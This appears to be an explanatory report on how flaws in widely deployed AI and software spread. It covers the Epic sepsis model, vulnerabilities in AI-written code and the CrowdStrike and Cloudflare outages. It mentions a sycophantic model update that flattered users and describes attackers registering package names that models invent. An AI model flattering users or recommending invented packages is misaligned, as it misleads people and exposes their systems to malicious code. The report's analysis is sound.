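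Grid rules may keep hosted chatbots out of control rooms for now. *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a set of slides by the American energy laboratory NLR, states that the security standards for the North American grid currently allow no cloud service, and proposes a language model that could run on a laptop instead. A flawed update like the one to GPT-4o couldn't reach such a model automatically. EPRI (2026), a research institute for the power industry, already offers a language-model assistant for control rooms to test. It helps staff sort alarms and answers their questions about the network. Its role is advisory, but staff would consult it in an emergency.

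Utilities are less cautious in their offices. Santee Cooper, South Carolina's public power and water company, is deploying several hundred licences for Google's Gemini Enterprise, according to Utility Dive. It plans to use agents to run multi-step processes autonomously but declined to say which ones. It is also adopting a Google weather model to forecast power demand. A one-degree error in the temperature forecast can throw off the demand estimate by about 100 megawatts, and the company may have to pay up to $100,000 an hour for emergency power if it does not have enough.

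The weather model is only advisory, and the loss to one company from a bad forecast would be modest. But if many neighbouring utilities relied on the same forecast, they could all run short in the same freezing hour and have to compete for emergency power.

### Finance and medical devices

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulate British finance, have asked more directly about authority than any of these inventories. Their 2024 survey of 118 firms found:

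| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 75% |
| AI uses with some automated decision-making | 55% |
| AI uses that make decisions fully autonomously | 2% |
| AI uses supplied by third parties | 33% |
| AI uses based on foundation models | 17% |

The 2% figure is only partly reassuring because it measures the share of uses, not decisions. A fraud filter that blocks card payments counts as one use, but it may make more decisions in a day than all of a bank's other AI systems combined. A blocked payment is usually easy to reverse, but a family wrongly refused a mortgage may lose the house.

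Firms rated 62% of their uses as low in importance to the business and 16% as high. But they were relying more on the same outside suppliers. The share of uses supplied by third parties had nearly doubled from 17% in 2022, and the three most common model suppliers made up 44% of all the model suppliers that firms named, up from 18%. Nearly half of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used. The survey predates most of the agents now on sale, so the 2% may be out of date.

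In health care, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had listed about 1,250 authorised AI-enabled medical devices by mid-2025, around three quarters of them in radiology. Most use older machine learning to measure or flag something in a scan that a doctor then reads. A few go further, such as a system authorised in 2018 that examines photographs of the retina for signs of diabetic eye disease and decides, without a specialist, whether to refer the patient.

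The list counts products, not the hospitals or patients that use them. It also omits much of the software that hospitals use to predict which patients will become ill. Hospitals have used Epic's sepsis model, for example, although the FDA never cleared it and it did not appear on the list.

### How the Epic sepsis model spread

The flaw in the Epic sepsis model spread entirely through integration, because no member of the public ever used the model directly. Epic trained the model, a fairly simple statistical formula, on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and released it to customers in 2017. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, which came with a record system they already had. It recalculated each patient's score every 15 minutes, and hospitals could set it to alert staff when the score passed a threshold.

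In June 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They examined 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. It produced alerts for 6,971 stays, only about one in eight of which involved sepsis.

An alert is most useful when doctors haven't already started treatment. Only 183 of the patients the model correctly flagged had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 hospital stays with an alert.

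A common measure of such models is the chance that a patient with the illness gets a higher score than one without it. Guessing would give 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but the Michigan team found 63%.

Part of the reason was that the model used antibiotic orders as a clue. Epic had also identified past cases of sepsis from hospitals' billing codes, which depend on what doctors diagnosed. In 2024, Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, found that the model scored 87% when they used predictions from the whole hospital stay. The score fell to 62% when they used only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they used only those made before doctors had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. That last score is little better than a coin toss, and it covers the period when doctors most needed the model's help.

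The model also caused a correlated failure in early 2020. At 24 hospitals that Wong and colleagues studied, daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% in the weeks around the first Covid-19 cases, though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Covid-19 can cause some of the same signs as sepsis. Staff at all the hospitals had to handle extra alerts in the same weeks, while preparing for a pandemic. Michigan turned its alerts off that April.

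Epic released an overhauled version of its sepsis model in October 2022. The new version no longer used antibiotic orders as a predictor and used a more standard definition of sepsis. Epic also recommended that each hospital train the model on its own patients. The original had been in use for about five years, including 16 months after the Michigan results appeared, while OpenAI's sycophantic update was in use for about five days.

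A flaw in a deeply integrated system isn't always easy to notice. When Epic's sepsis model misses a case, the case just looks hard to diagnose. To detect the flaw, someone has to compare thousands of scores with the patients' outcomes, and most hospitals lack the staff to do so. Epic also couldn't correct the model everywhere at once, because each hospital had to adopt the new version.

Nobody has counted the patients whom the flaw harmed. Doctors recognised many of the cases the model missed, and its misses mattered most if doctors had come to depend on it. The model could even help when staff followed up its alerts closely. In a randomised trial with about 600 emergency patients at a Cleveland hospital, Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues sent the alerts to both doctors and pharmacists. Patients with alerts typically received antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for those without.

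### Is AI gaining authority?

Most of the AI systems with the greatest authority today use older machine learning, not the generative AI that has the most users. This separation limits the harm a chatbot's flaw can do in a hospital or power station. Maven's use of Claude and Santee Cooper's planned agents suggest that the separation won't last, but there are no good figures on how quickly it is disappearing.

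In the American inventory, high-stakes uses of AI have grown more slowly than AI uses overall. Agencies reported 351 uses that affected rights or safety in 2024 and 445 high-impact uses in 2025, a rise of 27%, compared with 69% for all uses. The 2025 definition is narrower, so the true rise may be larger. The trend fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will spread slowly in high-consequence tasks.

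Individual institutions can move much faster. The FBI disclosed 50 uses in January 2026, and its chief AI officer later said 139 were approved, some of which she expected to be high-impact. The Pentagon's Maven had tens of thousands of users in 2024 and now has more than 100,000, according to a DefenseScoop headline. In March 2026, the deputy defense secretary ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a permanent programme with stable funding. Every Marine unit has had access to it since October.

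An AI system can also gain authority when the people who check it leave. The tax agency lost 63 employees who had been working on AI, FedTech reports. An IT official at the Department of Agriculture said staff cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a person involved in the department's AI decisions (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). If an office that used to check every recommendation starts approving them unread, the AI is in practice making the decisions, though the office may still list it as an adviser in its next inventory.

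## Can AI-written code carry flaws into critical software?

An inventory of AI systems covers the AI an organisation runs, but not the AI that helped write its other software. A water company that has never bought an AI product may still depend on code written by a language model. If that code has a flaw, correcting or withdrawing the model won't remove the flaw from the company's software.

### From a suggestion to a pumping station

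A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to read, write and test code. Suppose a programmer asks one for a function that reads messages from water pumps, and the agent leaves out a check on the length of each message. An attacker could then use an overly long message to overwrite adjacent memory and perhaps take control of the machine.

The programmer tries the function on ordinary messages, sees that it works and accepts it. The automated tests don't include an overlong message, so they pass. A colleague with several hundred changed lines to review approves them without noticing the flaw. The function goes into a shared library, a package of code that other programmers build into their own products. A manufacturer uses the library in its pump controllers, and a hundred water companies install the next update.

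All hundred companies can truthfully tell a regulator that they don't use AI. In the formula for weekly harm, the number of people exposed now depends on how many people rely on the library, even if few people use the model.

The flaw is also much harder to fix than one in a hosted chatbot. OpenAI removed its sycophantic update from its own servers within days. If an AI company trains its model to include the length check, programmers will get better code from then on, but the old function will stay in the library. Somebody has to find the flaw, the library's maintainers have to publish a fix, the manufacturer has to add it to the controllers' software, and each water company has to install the update, or its controllers will keep the flaw for as long as they run.

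At least one flaw in AI-written code seems to have reached a widely used cryptography library. *Vibe Security Radar*, a public tracker run by Georgia Tech's SSLab, lists exploitable flaws in such code. One entry links faulty code in wolfSSL, an encryption library often used in small devices, to the coding agent Devin. An attacker could compromise secret keys by briefly disturbing a certain type of chip. But the attacker would need physical access to each device, so this flaw is unlikely to affect many operators at once.

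### How much code does AI write?

In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell AI-written Python functions from human ones. Their human examples came mostly from 2018, before capable coding models existed. For the AI examples, they had one language model describe each human function in English and another write a new function from the description. They ran the classifier on 31 million functions from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They estimated that by December 2024 AI was writing 30.1% of the functions from contributors in the United States, compared with 24.3% in Germany and 11.7% in China.

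The share has probably grown since then, because coding agents have become much more common. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) cites a survey of over 15,000 professional programmers in which 68% used agents at work every day. It also cites Google's claim that agents generate 75% of the company's new code. Google sells AI coding tools, so it has an interest in reporting a high number.

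Neither figure measures how much AI-written code is in the software that runs pumps or power stations, much of which is written in older languages such as C. In *AI Code in the Wild*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the AI-written share of code in each language across 1,000 popular GitHub projects. They attributed 45% of files in TypeScript, a language for web applications, to AI, but only 27% in C and 25% in Java. They concluded that programmers are more cautious where errors have serious consequences.

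The conclusion is plausible, but the detector isn't accurate enough to support it. It was right about 72% of the time in tests, and its scores imply it would label about 29% of purely human files as AI-written. The result for C is therefore about what we would expect if AI had written none of the C code. The detector also attributed at least 60% of contributions in 2022 to AI, although ChatGPT wasn't released until the end of November that year.

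Some maintainers of important open-source software have set rules for AI-written code. Sun and colleagues mention that the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers, has a formal policy on contributions written with AI. But *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that guidelines for AI agents were still scarce.

### Do coding models still write insecure code?

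The best-known early test is *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), which examined GitHub Copilot, then a kind of autocomplete for programmers. Roughly 40% of its completions were vulnerable in situations where security mattered. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) reports that a 2023 replication found that 27% of suggestions were insecure, down from 37%.

People can reject a bad suggestion, so other researchers tested programmers and assistants together. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) found that people with an assistant wrote significantly less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe it was secure. An overconfident programmer has less reason to check. However, in another experiment from the same period, AI suggestions led to only about 10% more security bugs in C.

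Evidence is mixed on whether newer models write more secure code. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a test in which 45% of AI-written samples failed security checks and newer, larger models did no better. Sun and colleagues cite other tests in which newer generations produced fewer vulnerabilities, though they still produced some.

Sun and colleagues' own experiments test whether agents copy flaws from the code around them, a question that matters more for old infrastructure software. In the first, an agent had to write a small web application in a folder containing other, finished applications that it didn't need for the task. Across 96 tasks, the share of applications that both worked and were secure was 3.4% lower on average when the neighbouring applications were insecure than when the folder contained no other applications.

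The second experiment used five real C and C++ projects. The researchers removed code from a place where the project had once had a vulnerability, such as a missing length check, and asked the agent to fill the gap. They prepared 20 pairs of tasks, with similar code elsewhere in the project secure in one version and insecure in the other. They then attacked the finished program with an exploit for the original vulnerability. The share of secure solutions was on average 35.4% lower when the similar code was insecure.

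All the agents wrote less secure code when the surrounding code was insecure, including the agents based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which took part only in the second experiment. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to explain their vulnerable code, in 76.5% of cases they said they had followed code elsewhere in the project. Warning the agents about existing code reduced the copying but didn't stop it.

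The researchers chose places where mistakes were especially likely, so the second experiment doesn't measure how often agents write vulnerable code in everyday work. But it shows how agents could copy one old human error into new code many times. Choosing another company's agent wouldn't prevent this, since all the agents in the experiment copied errors. Agents also wrote safer web applications next to secure ones than they did alone, so repairing old code should make new code safer too.

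### What happens in real projects?

AI-written code looks better in studies of real projects. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) examined 37,623 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from December 2024 to July 2025. A program searched the added code for eight kinds of suspicious pattern, such as a password written directly into the code. It found at least one in 2.9% of the AI agents' pull requests that it could analyse, compared with 4.6% of people's.

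Results differed a lot between agents. Within 90 days, projects reversed 6.1% of the accepted changes from OpenAI's Codex, 9.5% of Claude Code's and 14.5% of Devin's, compared with 11.5% of people's. Claude Code's typical pull request, though, was several times larger than the others.

People may give agents easier tasks than the ones they keep for themselves, which would make the agents look better. A suspicious pattern also isn't always a vulnerability, and a program that looks for patterns can easily overlook a missing check. In *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Schreiber and Tippe (2025) ran a more thorough scanner on 7,703 files that developers had credited to AI tools, mostly ChatGPT. It found nothing in 87.9% of the files and 4,241 weaknesses in the rest, an average of between four and five per affected file.

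The laboratory and field results don't necessarily conflict. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* used tasks where security was at stake, while Kraishan's sample includes whatever people asked agents to do.

Even if AI-written code is safer on average, the total number of flaws could still grow if projects accept much more code. At Kraishan's rates, a project that gave all its work to agents and accepted 60% more changes would have about as many suspicious changes as before.

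### The same invented package in thousands of programs

The monoculture argument applies to AI-written code if models give many programmers the same mistake. The clearest evidence that they do comes from models' references to software packages that don't exist.

Programmers install most ready-made code packages by name from public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes recommend a package that sounds real but isn't in the registry. An attacker can register the invented name and upload malicious code. The next programmer who follows the model's advice will install that code.

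Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often models do this, and Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the work with newer models:

| | Spracklen and colleagues | Churilov |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 16 | 5 |
| Code samples | 576,000 | 199,840 |
| Package references that were invented | 19.7% | 3.6–5.0%, depending on the model |
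| Different invented names | 205,474 | 2,282 |

The older average is high mainly because 21.7% of the packages referenced by open-source models did not exist, compared with 5.2% for commercial models. The best model in 2026 was no better than the best in 2024.

To test whether the errors were random, Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each ten more times. The same invented name reappeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. By Cattell and colleagues' test of repeatability, many of these errors are flaws in the model, while others are ordinary mistakes.

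A programmer who gets an invented name from one company's model has a good chance of seeing it in another's, even though 81% of the invented names came from only one model. Churilov found that only 104 of the 2,282 names, less than 5%, came from all five models, but the models used them so often that they account for 2,699 of the 6,363 invented references in the study, or 42%. Churilov suggests that the models learned some of these names from the same tutorials, which refer to real packages by informal names.

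Few attackers seem to have exploited the invented package names so far. About 1% of the names appeared in a registry within six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Some of the registrations may have come from researchers or people trying to block attackers. The registries also prohibit some names. *WildCode Revisited* (2025), which studied code from real chatbot conversations, found that package names appearing in hundreds of snippets were always real, so this problem mainly affects less common packages.

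An invented name is also easy to notice if nobody has registered it, because the installation fails. The missing length check in the pump software gives no such sign. If models repeat that kind of error as often as they repeat invented package names, the same vulnerability could be in many unrelated products. Wang and colleagues claim to have found near-identical insecure code in separate projects, but they used their unreliable detector to decide which code was AI-written.

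### Can reviewers keep up?

A flaw reaches a library only if the people and tests in between miss it. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 reviewers said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. Some programmers are also letting AI write more of their code. *SWE-chat* (2026), which studied logs from users of one coding tool, found that "vibe coding", in which people leave the code to the agent, rose from under 20% of sessions in February to over 50% within months.

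*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies a company that told its programmers to double their output with AI. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Late in the study, the company began letting AI approve some changes automatically.

The study estimates that pull requests per programmer rose to about 1.8 times the earlier number. If that increase applies to the same period as the review figures, people reviewed nearly 40% more pull requests per programmer than before. The number that no person reviewed would have grown about fivefold, because the total rose and the unreviewed share went from 11% to 32%.

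The number of changes the company later reversed rose more slowly, to 1.4 times the earlier figure. This suggests that the extra code wasn't unusually faulty, but doesn't show that it was secure. Programmers reverse a change when they notice a problem, and a vulnerability may cause no visible problem until somebody exploits it.

Open-source projects have similar gaps. *On Autopilot?* found that most pull requests written with AI were closed without explicit review. About two thirds came from people who didn't own the code they were changing, and projects approved newcomers' changes faster and with less scrutiny than core members'. A maker of pump controllers may test its products far more carefully than these projects, but it may assume that the maintainers of a popular library have already checked the code.

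### Can AI find and repair these flaws?

The same agents that write vulnerable code can often recognise it. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to review their own vulnerable solutions, the agents identified the vulnerability in 69.9% of cases. Suppose a company doubles its output and has an agent review every change. If the agent catches 70% of the vulnerabilities and programmers fix all the ones it catches, the company will ship 40% fewer vulnerabilities than before either change.

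That is probably too optimistic. All the code in this part of the test was vulnerable, so the result doesn't show how often agents raise false alarms about safe code. Programmers who get many false alarms may start to ignore them. The agents also missed about 30% of the vulnerabilities, and a second agent could miss many of the same ones if models' errors are as correlated here as in other tasks.

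AI-written repairs can introduce new weaknesses. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) scanned 675 pull requests in which agents worked on security. Some added flaws, including ones that let an attacker run commands on the machine.

Wang and colleagues tried to compare how many vulnerabilities AI creates with how many it fixes, but their results contradict each other. In one analysis, AI introduced more vulnerabilities than it fixed in every programming language, while in another it fixed more throughout 2022. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) takes a more direct approach and looks for signs of agents, such as a credit to Claude or Copilot, in the code changes behind published security fixes.

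AI can help find a flaw in a library faster, but the fix still has to reach every product that uses the library. Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. A water company that takes a year to install updates could therefore be in more danger after somebody finds the flaw than before.

### Has AI-written code caused a major outage or breach?

Georgia Tech's Vibe Security Radar provides the most direct evidence that AI-written vulnerabilities reach published software. According to its own description, the tracker starts with a security fix and traces it back to the change that introduced the vulnerability. It then looks for signs that an AI tool wrote that change and uses a language model to check whether the AI-written code caused the vulnerability.

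The tracker found 78 such vulnerabilities between May 2025 and 24 March 2026 and rated 43 of them high or critical. InfoSecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports 6 in January, 15 in February and at least 35 in March. Programmers were also using agents more in those months, so the rise doesn't show that AI-written code was getting worse.

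The 78 cases are less than 0.2% of the 46,831 security advisories the tracker had scanned. But only 24% of the advisories had a fix to trace, and the cases are about 0.7% of those. The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* quotes Hanqing Zhao, one of the Georgia Tech researchers, who calls the count a lower bound. His example is OpenClaw, an AI assistant with more than 300 security advisories. AI seems to have written much of its code, but most traces of AI use are gone, so the researchers could confirm only about 20 cases.

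An attacker could use these vulnerabilities, but the count doesn't show whether anyone has, so it isn't evidence that AI-written code has caused a major outage or breach. To establish that, investigators would have to find the flaw responsible and prove that a model wrote it. They routinely find the flaw after a serious failure, but proving that a model wrote it may be impossible if the programmer left no record of using AI.

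## What did the July 2024 CrowdStrike outage show?

A flaw in widely used software can stop many organisations at once, whether a person or a model wrote the code. On 19 July 2024, the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at airlines, banks and hospitals. CrowdStrike's product contains AI models, but they didn't cause the crash. The outage is a useful precedent because CrowdStrike, Microsoft and outside researchers have documented it in unusual detail. Their evidence helps show how much of the damage came from the number of machines that crashed and how much from what those machines were used for.

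### How one small file crashed Windows

CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches a computer for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains that security companies want to run software there because it can see activity across the whole machine, can start before most malicious software does, and is hard for an attacker to switch off. But Windows can do little to contain a failure in the kernel, so a crash there stops the whole computer rather than a single program that the user can reopen.

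CrowdStrike updated Falcon in two ways. It released new versions of the program, which customers could install when they chose. It also sent small files, called channel files, straight to customers' machines. These files contained patterns to search for, so that Falcon could recognise new attacks without a new version.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a version of Falcon from February 2024. That version could look for attacks that abuse the ways Windows programs pass data to each other. The search patterns for these attacks had 21 fields, but Falcon's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them.

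At first the mismatch did no harm. Every pattern CrowdStrike sent out had a wildcard in the 21st field, so any value would match and Falcon never needed the missing one. On 19 July, almost five months after the release, the company sent a new version of Channel File 291 in which one pattern required a particular value in the 21st field. Falcon tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, reached memory it couldn't use (an out-of-bounds read), and crashed Windows. Because Falcon starts early in the boot process, many machines crashed again after restarting.

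### Why the tests missed it

CrowdStrike had tested the new feature, but never with a specific value in the 21st field. Its 12 automated test cases all used a wildcard there, and a stress test in March used a pattern that matched any value. The company also ran a program to check each channel file before release, but had designed it on the assumption that Falcon would supply 21 values, so the file passed.

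By July, four earlier patterns of the same type had worked without trouble. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company relied on this record, the March stress test and its checking program when it released the new file. It now tests every new pattern, not just the first of each type. OpenAI's tests of the sycophantic GPT-4o had a similar gap.

### 78 minutes live, days of repair

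CrowdStrike released the faulty file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Computers that were off or offline throughout that time were not affected. But the correction came over the internet, and CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* acknowledges that some computers might crash too often to download it. Staff had to repair those machines by hand, one at a time.

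Delta Air Lines reset 40,000 servers by hand, according to the public radio station WGLT (2024). If each took 15 minutes, that would be 10,000 hours of work. By 29 July, ten days after the crash, the number of Windows machines online with Falcon across all customers was back to about 99% of its earlier level.

### Few machines, large losses

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that CrowdStrike's update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. ChatGPT has about 140 times as many weekly users as there were affected devices. Microsoft attributes the wide disruption to the use of CrowdStrike by companies that run many critical services. Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reports that CrowdStrike had about 15% of the market for security software but worked with 298 of the 500 largest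 American companies.

Delta was one of the worst affected. It cancelled about 7,000 flights over several days and expected to lose $380 million in revenue and spend another $170 million on passengers' expenses and crews, Fortune (2024) reports. The outage disrupted the system that matches pilots and flight attendants with flights. Delta's planes were also over 90% full that weekend, so it had few empty seats to offer stranded passengers. Southwest and Alaska, which didn't use CrowdStrike, had relatively few cancellations, according to another Fortune (2024) article.

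Webster (2024) reports that Delta's operations returned to normal four days after most other large airlines had nearly recovered. Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, said that it relied on CrowdStrike and Microsoft more heavily than any other airline did. But Delta is suing CrowdStrike, so it has a reason to blame its supplier. Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage* reports that CrowdStrike and Microsoft both claim Delta turned down their help. Other airlines received the same file and recovered sooner, so the flaw alone can't explain Delta's delay.

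Airline passengers had never chosen CrowdStrike, and they couldn't recover their losses from it. In June 2025, a federal judge dismissed their lawsuit against the company because the law that deregulated US airlines overrode their claims.

Hospitals mostly recovered faster, but their patients had more at stake. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, looked for hospital systems that stopped responding over the internet. They were already scanning these systems every few hours to monitor ransomware attacks, so they could compare 19 July with the two weeks before it. They detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals, or 34%. The connections that other software uses to fetch patient records failed 128 times on 19 July, up from about six times a day before the outage.

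The team examined 1,098 disrupted services and judged that 239 directly concerned patient care. These included staff portals for viewing records, systems for viewing scans, and fetal monitors. Most services recovered within six hours, but about 8% were down for more than two days.

The scans can't show whether any patient was harmed, and a system that disappears from the internet may still work inside the hospital. The data also come mostly from hospitals that use Epic's records software. A few of the disruptions may have had another cause, since Microsoft's cloud service had an outage in the central United States on 18 July, according to Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024).

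Parametrix, which sells insurance against outages, also produced the best-known estimate of the financial cost. Its *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) puts the direct loss to Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft at $5.4 billion, or about $44 million for each company affected. "Direct" covers lost revenue and extra expenses, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*. Health care and banking suffered 57% of the loss, although they bring in only 20% of the Fortune 500's revenue. The 130 manufacturers on the list lost $36 million in total.

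Parametrix based these figures on its monitoring of about 6,000 technology businesses and on an unpublished loss model, so outsiders can't check them. It released the estimate on 24 July, the day before Delta got back to normal. The estimate leaves out smaller companies, most of the world outside the United States, and knock-on losses to other businesses, so the full cost was probably higher.

On the other hand, Parametrix sells outage insurance, so it benefits when other companies fear outages. It also estimated that insurance would cover only 10–20% of the loss, which is an argument for buying more insurance. Gorelick (2024) reports that Guy Carpenter and CyberCube, which also serve the insurance industry, agreed that most of the damage was uninsured. This supports Parametrix's estimate of the insured share, but not its estimate of the total loss.

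Even if the Fortune 500 had owned all 8.5 million machines, $5.4 billion would come to about $635 per machine. In the invented example of the chatbot that gives bad subscription advice, the average loss was one cent per person exposed.

### Depth or concentration?

The crash was so damaging because Falcon ran in the kernel, customers received the update simultaneously, some of them provided essential services, and repairs were slow. Some of these factors reflect integration depth, while others reflect concentration, meaning that many organisations depend on the same supplier.

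Falcon runs in the kernel, which is a form of integration depth. The same error in an ordinary program would have crashed that program but left the computer running. Depth also slowed the repair, because computers that kept crashing couldn't download a fix.

The customers' importance involves both concentration and integration depth. More than half of America's largest companies used one supplier's software, and integration was deep enough that an airline couldn't match crews with planes when its servers stopped. Airline schedules are also tightly coupled, so a crew stranded in one city delays its next flight too.

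If the same file had crashed 8.5 million home computers instead, its reach would have been the same, but most owners would have lost a few days' use of a computer, and airlines would have kept flying. If airlines and hospitals had divided their business evenly among ten security companies, each hospital that received the bad file would have suffered just as much. But only about a tenth as many hospitals would have received it, and nearby hospitals could have taken some of their patients.

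Variety in operating systems protected the software and IT industry. Only 21% of the software and IT companies in Parametrix's analysis had outages, because most run Linux, which the update didn't affect. Many other businesses rely on these companies' services, so more outages among them would have spread the disruption much further.

CrowdStrike chose to send the update to customers simultaneously, a decision separate from integration depth and concentration. It could change that method of delivery without moving its software out of the kernel or losing customers. Simultaneous delivery made concentration far more dangerous, because the file reached customers everywhere before the first ones to crash could warn the rest.

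### What a staged rollout would have changed

In a staged rollout, a company releases a change to a small group first and widens the release only if nothing goes wrong. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of the affected machines and waited two hours, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Two hours would have been enough because the crashes began soon after the file arrived and the company withdrew it after 78 minutes.

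CrowdStrike already released new versions of Falcon in stages, first to its own computers, then to early adopters, and then to everyone. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. The faulty code from February went through all these stages unnoticed because no pattern had triggered it yet. The July file triggered it, but it was a channel file, and channel files skipped the stages. It also reached customers who had deliberately stayed behind, unless their version of Falcon was older than February's.

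Releasing an update in stages leaves most of a security company's customers without protection against a new attack while the company waits to see whether the first machines crash. CrowdStrike has nevertheless begun to release channel files in stages, pausing after each stage to collect data, and lets customers decide when and where to install them.

Other companies have also responded. Microsoft's *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024) describes a summit where Microsoft and other security companies discussed safer ways to release updates. CRN's *Microsoft OS Security CVP Weston Is Working With Competitors* reports that members of Microsoft's programme for security companies are improving their release practices.

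A staged rollout works only if the problem appears before the next stage begins. A pause of a few hours between stages would probably not have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy, which took days to become clear.

### The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

Cloudflare provides security and other services for about a fifth of all websites. On 18 November 2025, a fault in its network blocked access to many of them. Semafor's *Cloudflare outage takes down large parts of the internet* (2025) lists ChatGPT, Claude and X among the sites affected. Bloomberg's *Widespread Cloudflare Outage Blocks NJ Transit, ChatGPT Websites* (2025) also lists the website of New Jersey's public transport operator.

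The fault involved a machine-learning model, though the model wasn't the cause. Cloudflare uses the model to estimate whether each request to a website comes from a person or a bot. The model requires a file listing the traits it uses to make this estimate. Cloudflare regenerates the file every few minutes and sends it to its whole network so the model can keep up with new kinds of bot.

As Cloudflare (2025) explains, a change to database permissions that morning filled the file with duplicate entries. The model normally used about 60 traits, and the software allowed up to 200. The faulty file had more than 200, so the software crashed while loading it.

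A gradual rollout made this fault harder to diagnose. Cloudflare was changing its database one part at a time, so each file was good or bad depending on which part produced it. The network kept recovering and failing again, and engineers at first suspected an attack. Staging the database change gave little protection, because each file went to every machine at once.

Cloudflare repaired the damage much faster than CrowdStrike's customers did, because it ran the affected machines itself and website owners had nothing to repair. Its engineers sent out an older copy of the file and restarted the software. Most traffic was back to normal about three hours after the first errors, and everything worked again by that evening (UTC).

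The Cloudflare outage also exposed a weakness in using one AI developer as a backup for another. ChatGPT and Claude come from rival companies, but both of their websites depended on Cloudflare, so a hospital that kept one as a backup for the other could have lost both at once. Such failures aren't rare. Computer Weekly mentions a 15-hour outage at Amazon's cloud service a month earlier, and the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes notes that Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December.

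### Is a flawed AI model like a faulty update?

Cloudflare customers on an older version of its software saw no error pages. The network kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, which marked them all as likely bots. Websites that used the score to block bots would have turned away real people, although the software reported no error. A flaw in an AI model is more likely to cause unreported mistakes like these than a crash like CrowdStrike's.

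A crash is hard to miss because it stops work and looks the same on every machine. A model's flaw can be harder to notice, because it may appear in only some conversations and a wrong answer can look as convincing as a right one. Epic's sepsis model stayed in use for about five years before the company overhauled it.

A crash can also be safer than a wrong output. If the ordering software in the heart drug example stopped working, staff would notice and go back to ordering by hand, whereas software that gave a wrong dose would keep running for the next patient.

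Staged rollout gives less protection against flaws like this. Suppose the maker of the ordering software gives a new model to 1% of its hospitals, which together order 2,000 doses a day. If every order failed, the maker would know within minutes. But if one order in 1,000 is wrong, we would expect only two wrong orders on the first day. If pharmacists notice and report half of such errors, the maker can expect one report that day, but there is a 37% chance that it gets none. It would have to wait three days to reduce that chance to 5%. Even then, it might treat a single report as an ordinary mistake.

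A flaw in a hosted model is easier to correct than the CrowdStrike fault, because the developer can restore an earlier version centrally. Models that customers have downloaded or manufacturers have built into equipment may need repairs site by site, as the crashed computers did.

But restoring the old model doesn't correct the answers the flawed one gave. Once Cloudflare replaced its file, visitors only had to reload the page. A model's wrong answers remain wherever people have used them, such as in a patient's record or a code library. A hospital that went back to the old model on Friday would still have to find every patient who had received a wrong dose since Monday.

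## Can light use by billions of people harm a society?

A hospital can, with enough work, list the patients who received a wrong dose, but if a flaw makes a hundred million people slightly angrier or more anxious, nobody can list them, and each person's change may be too small to notice. Social media is the best available test of whether such small effects can add up to serious harm. Its recommender systems, which choose and rank what each user sees, influenced billions of people even though no hospital, bank or ministry had to build them into its decisions.

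### Why small effects can add up

Suppose a million people use a system that moves each person's opinion on some issue by one point on a 100-point scale. If it moves people in random directions, the changes nearly cancel out, and average opinion typically shifts by about a thousandth of a point. If a flaw moves everyone in the same direction, the average shifts by a full point.

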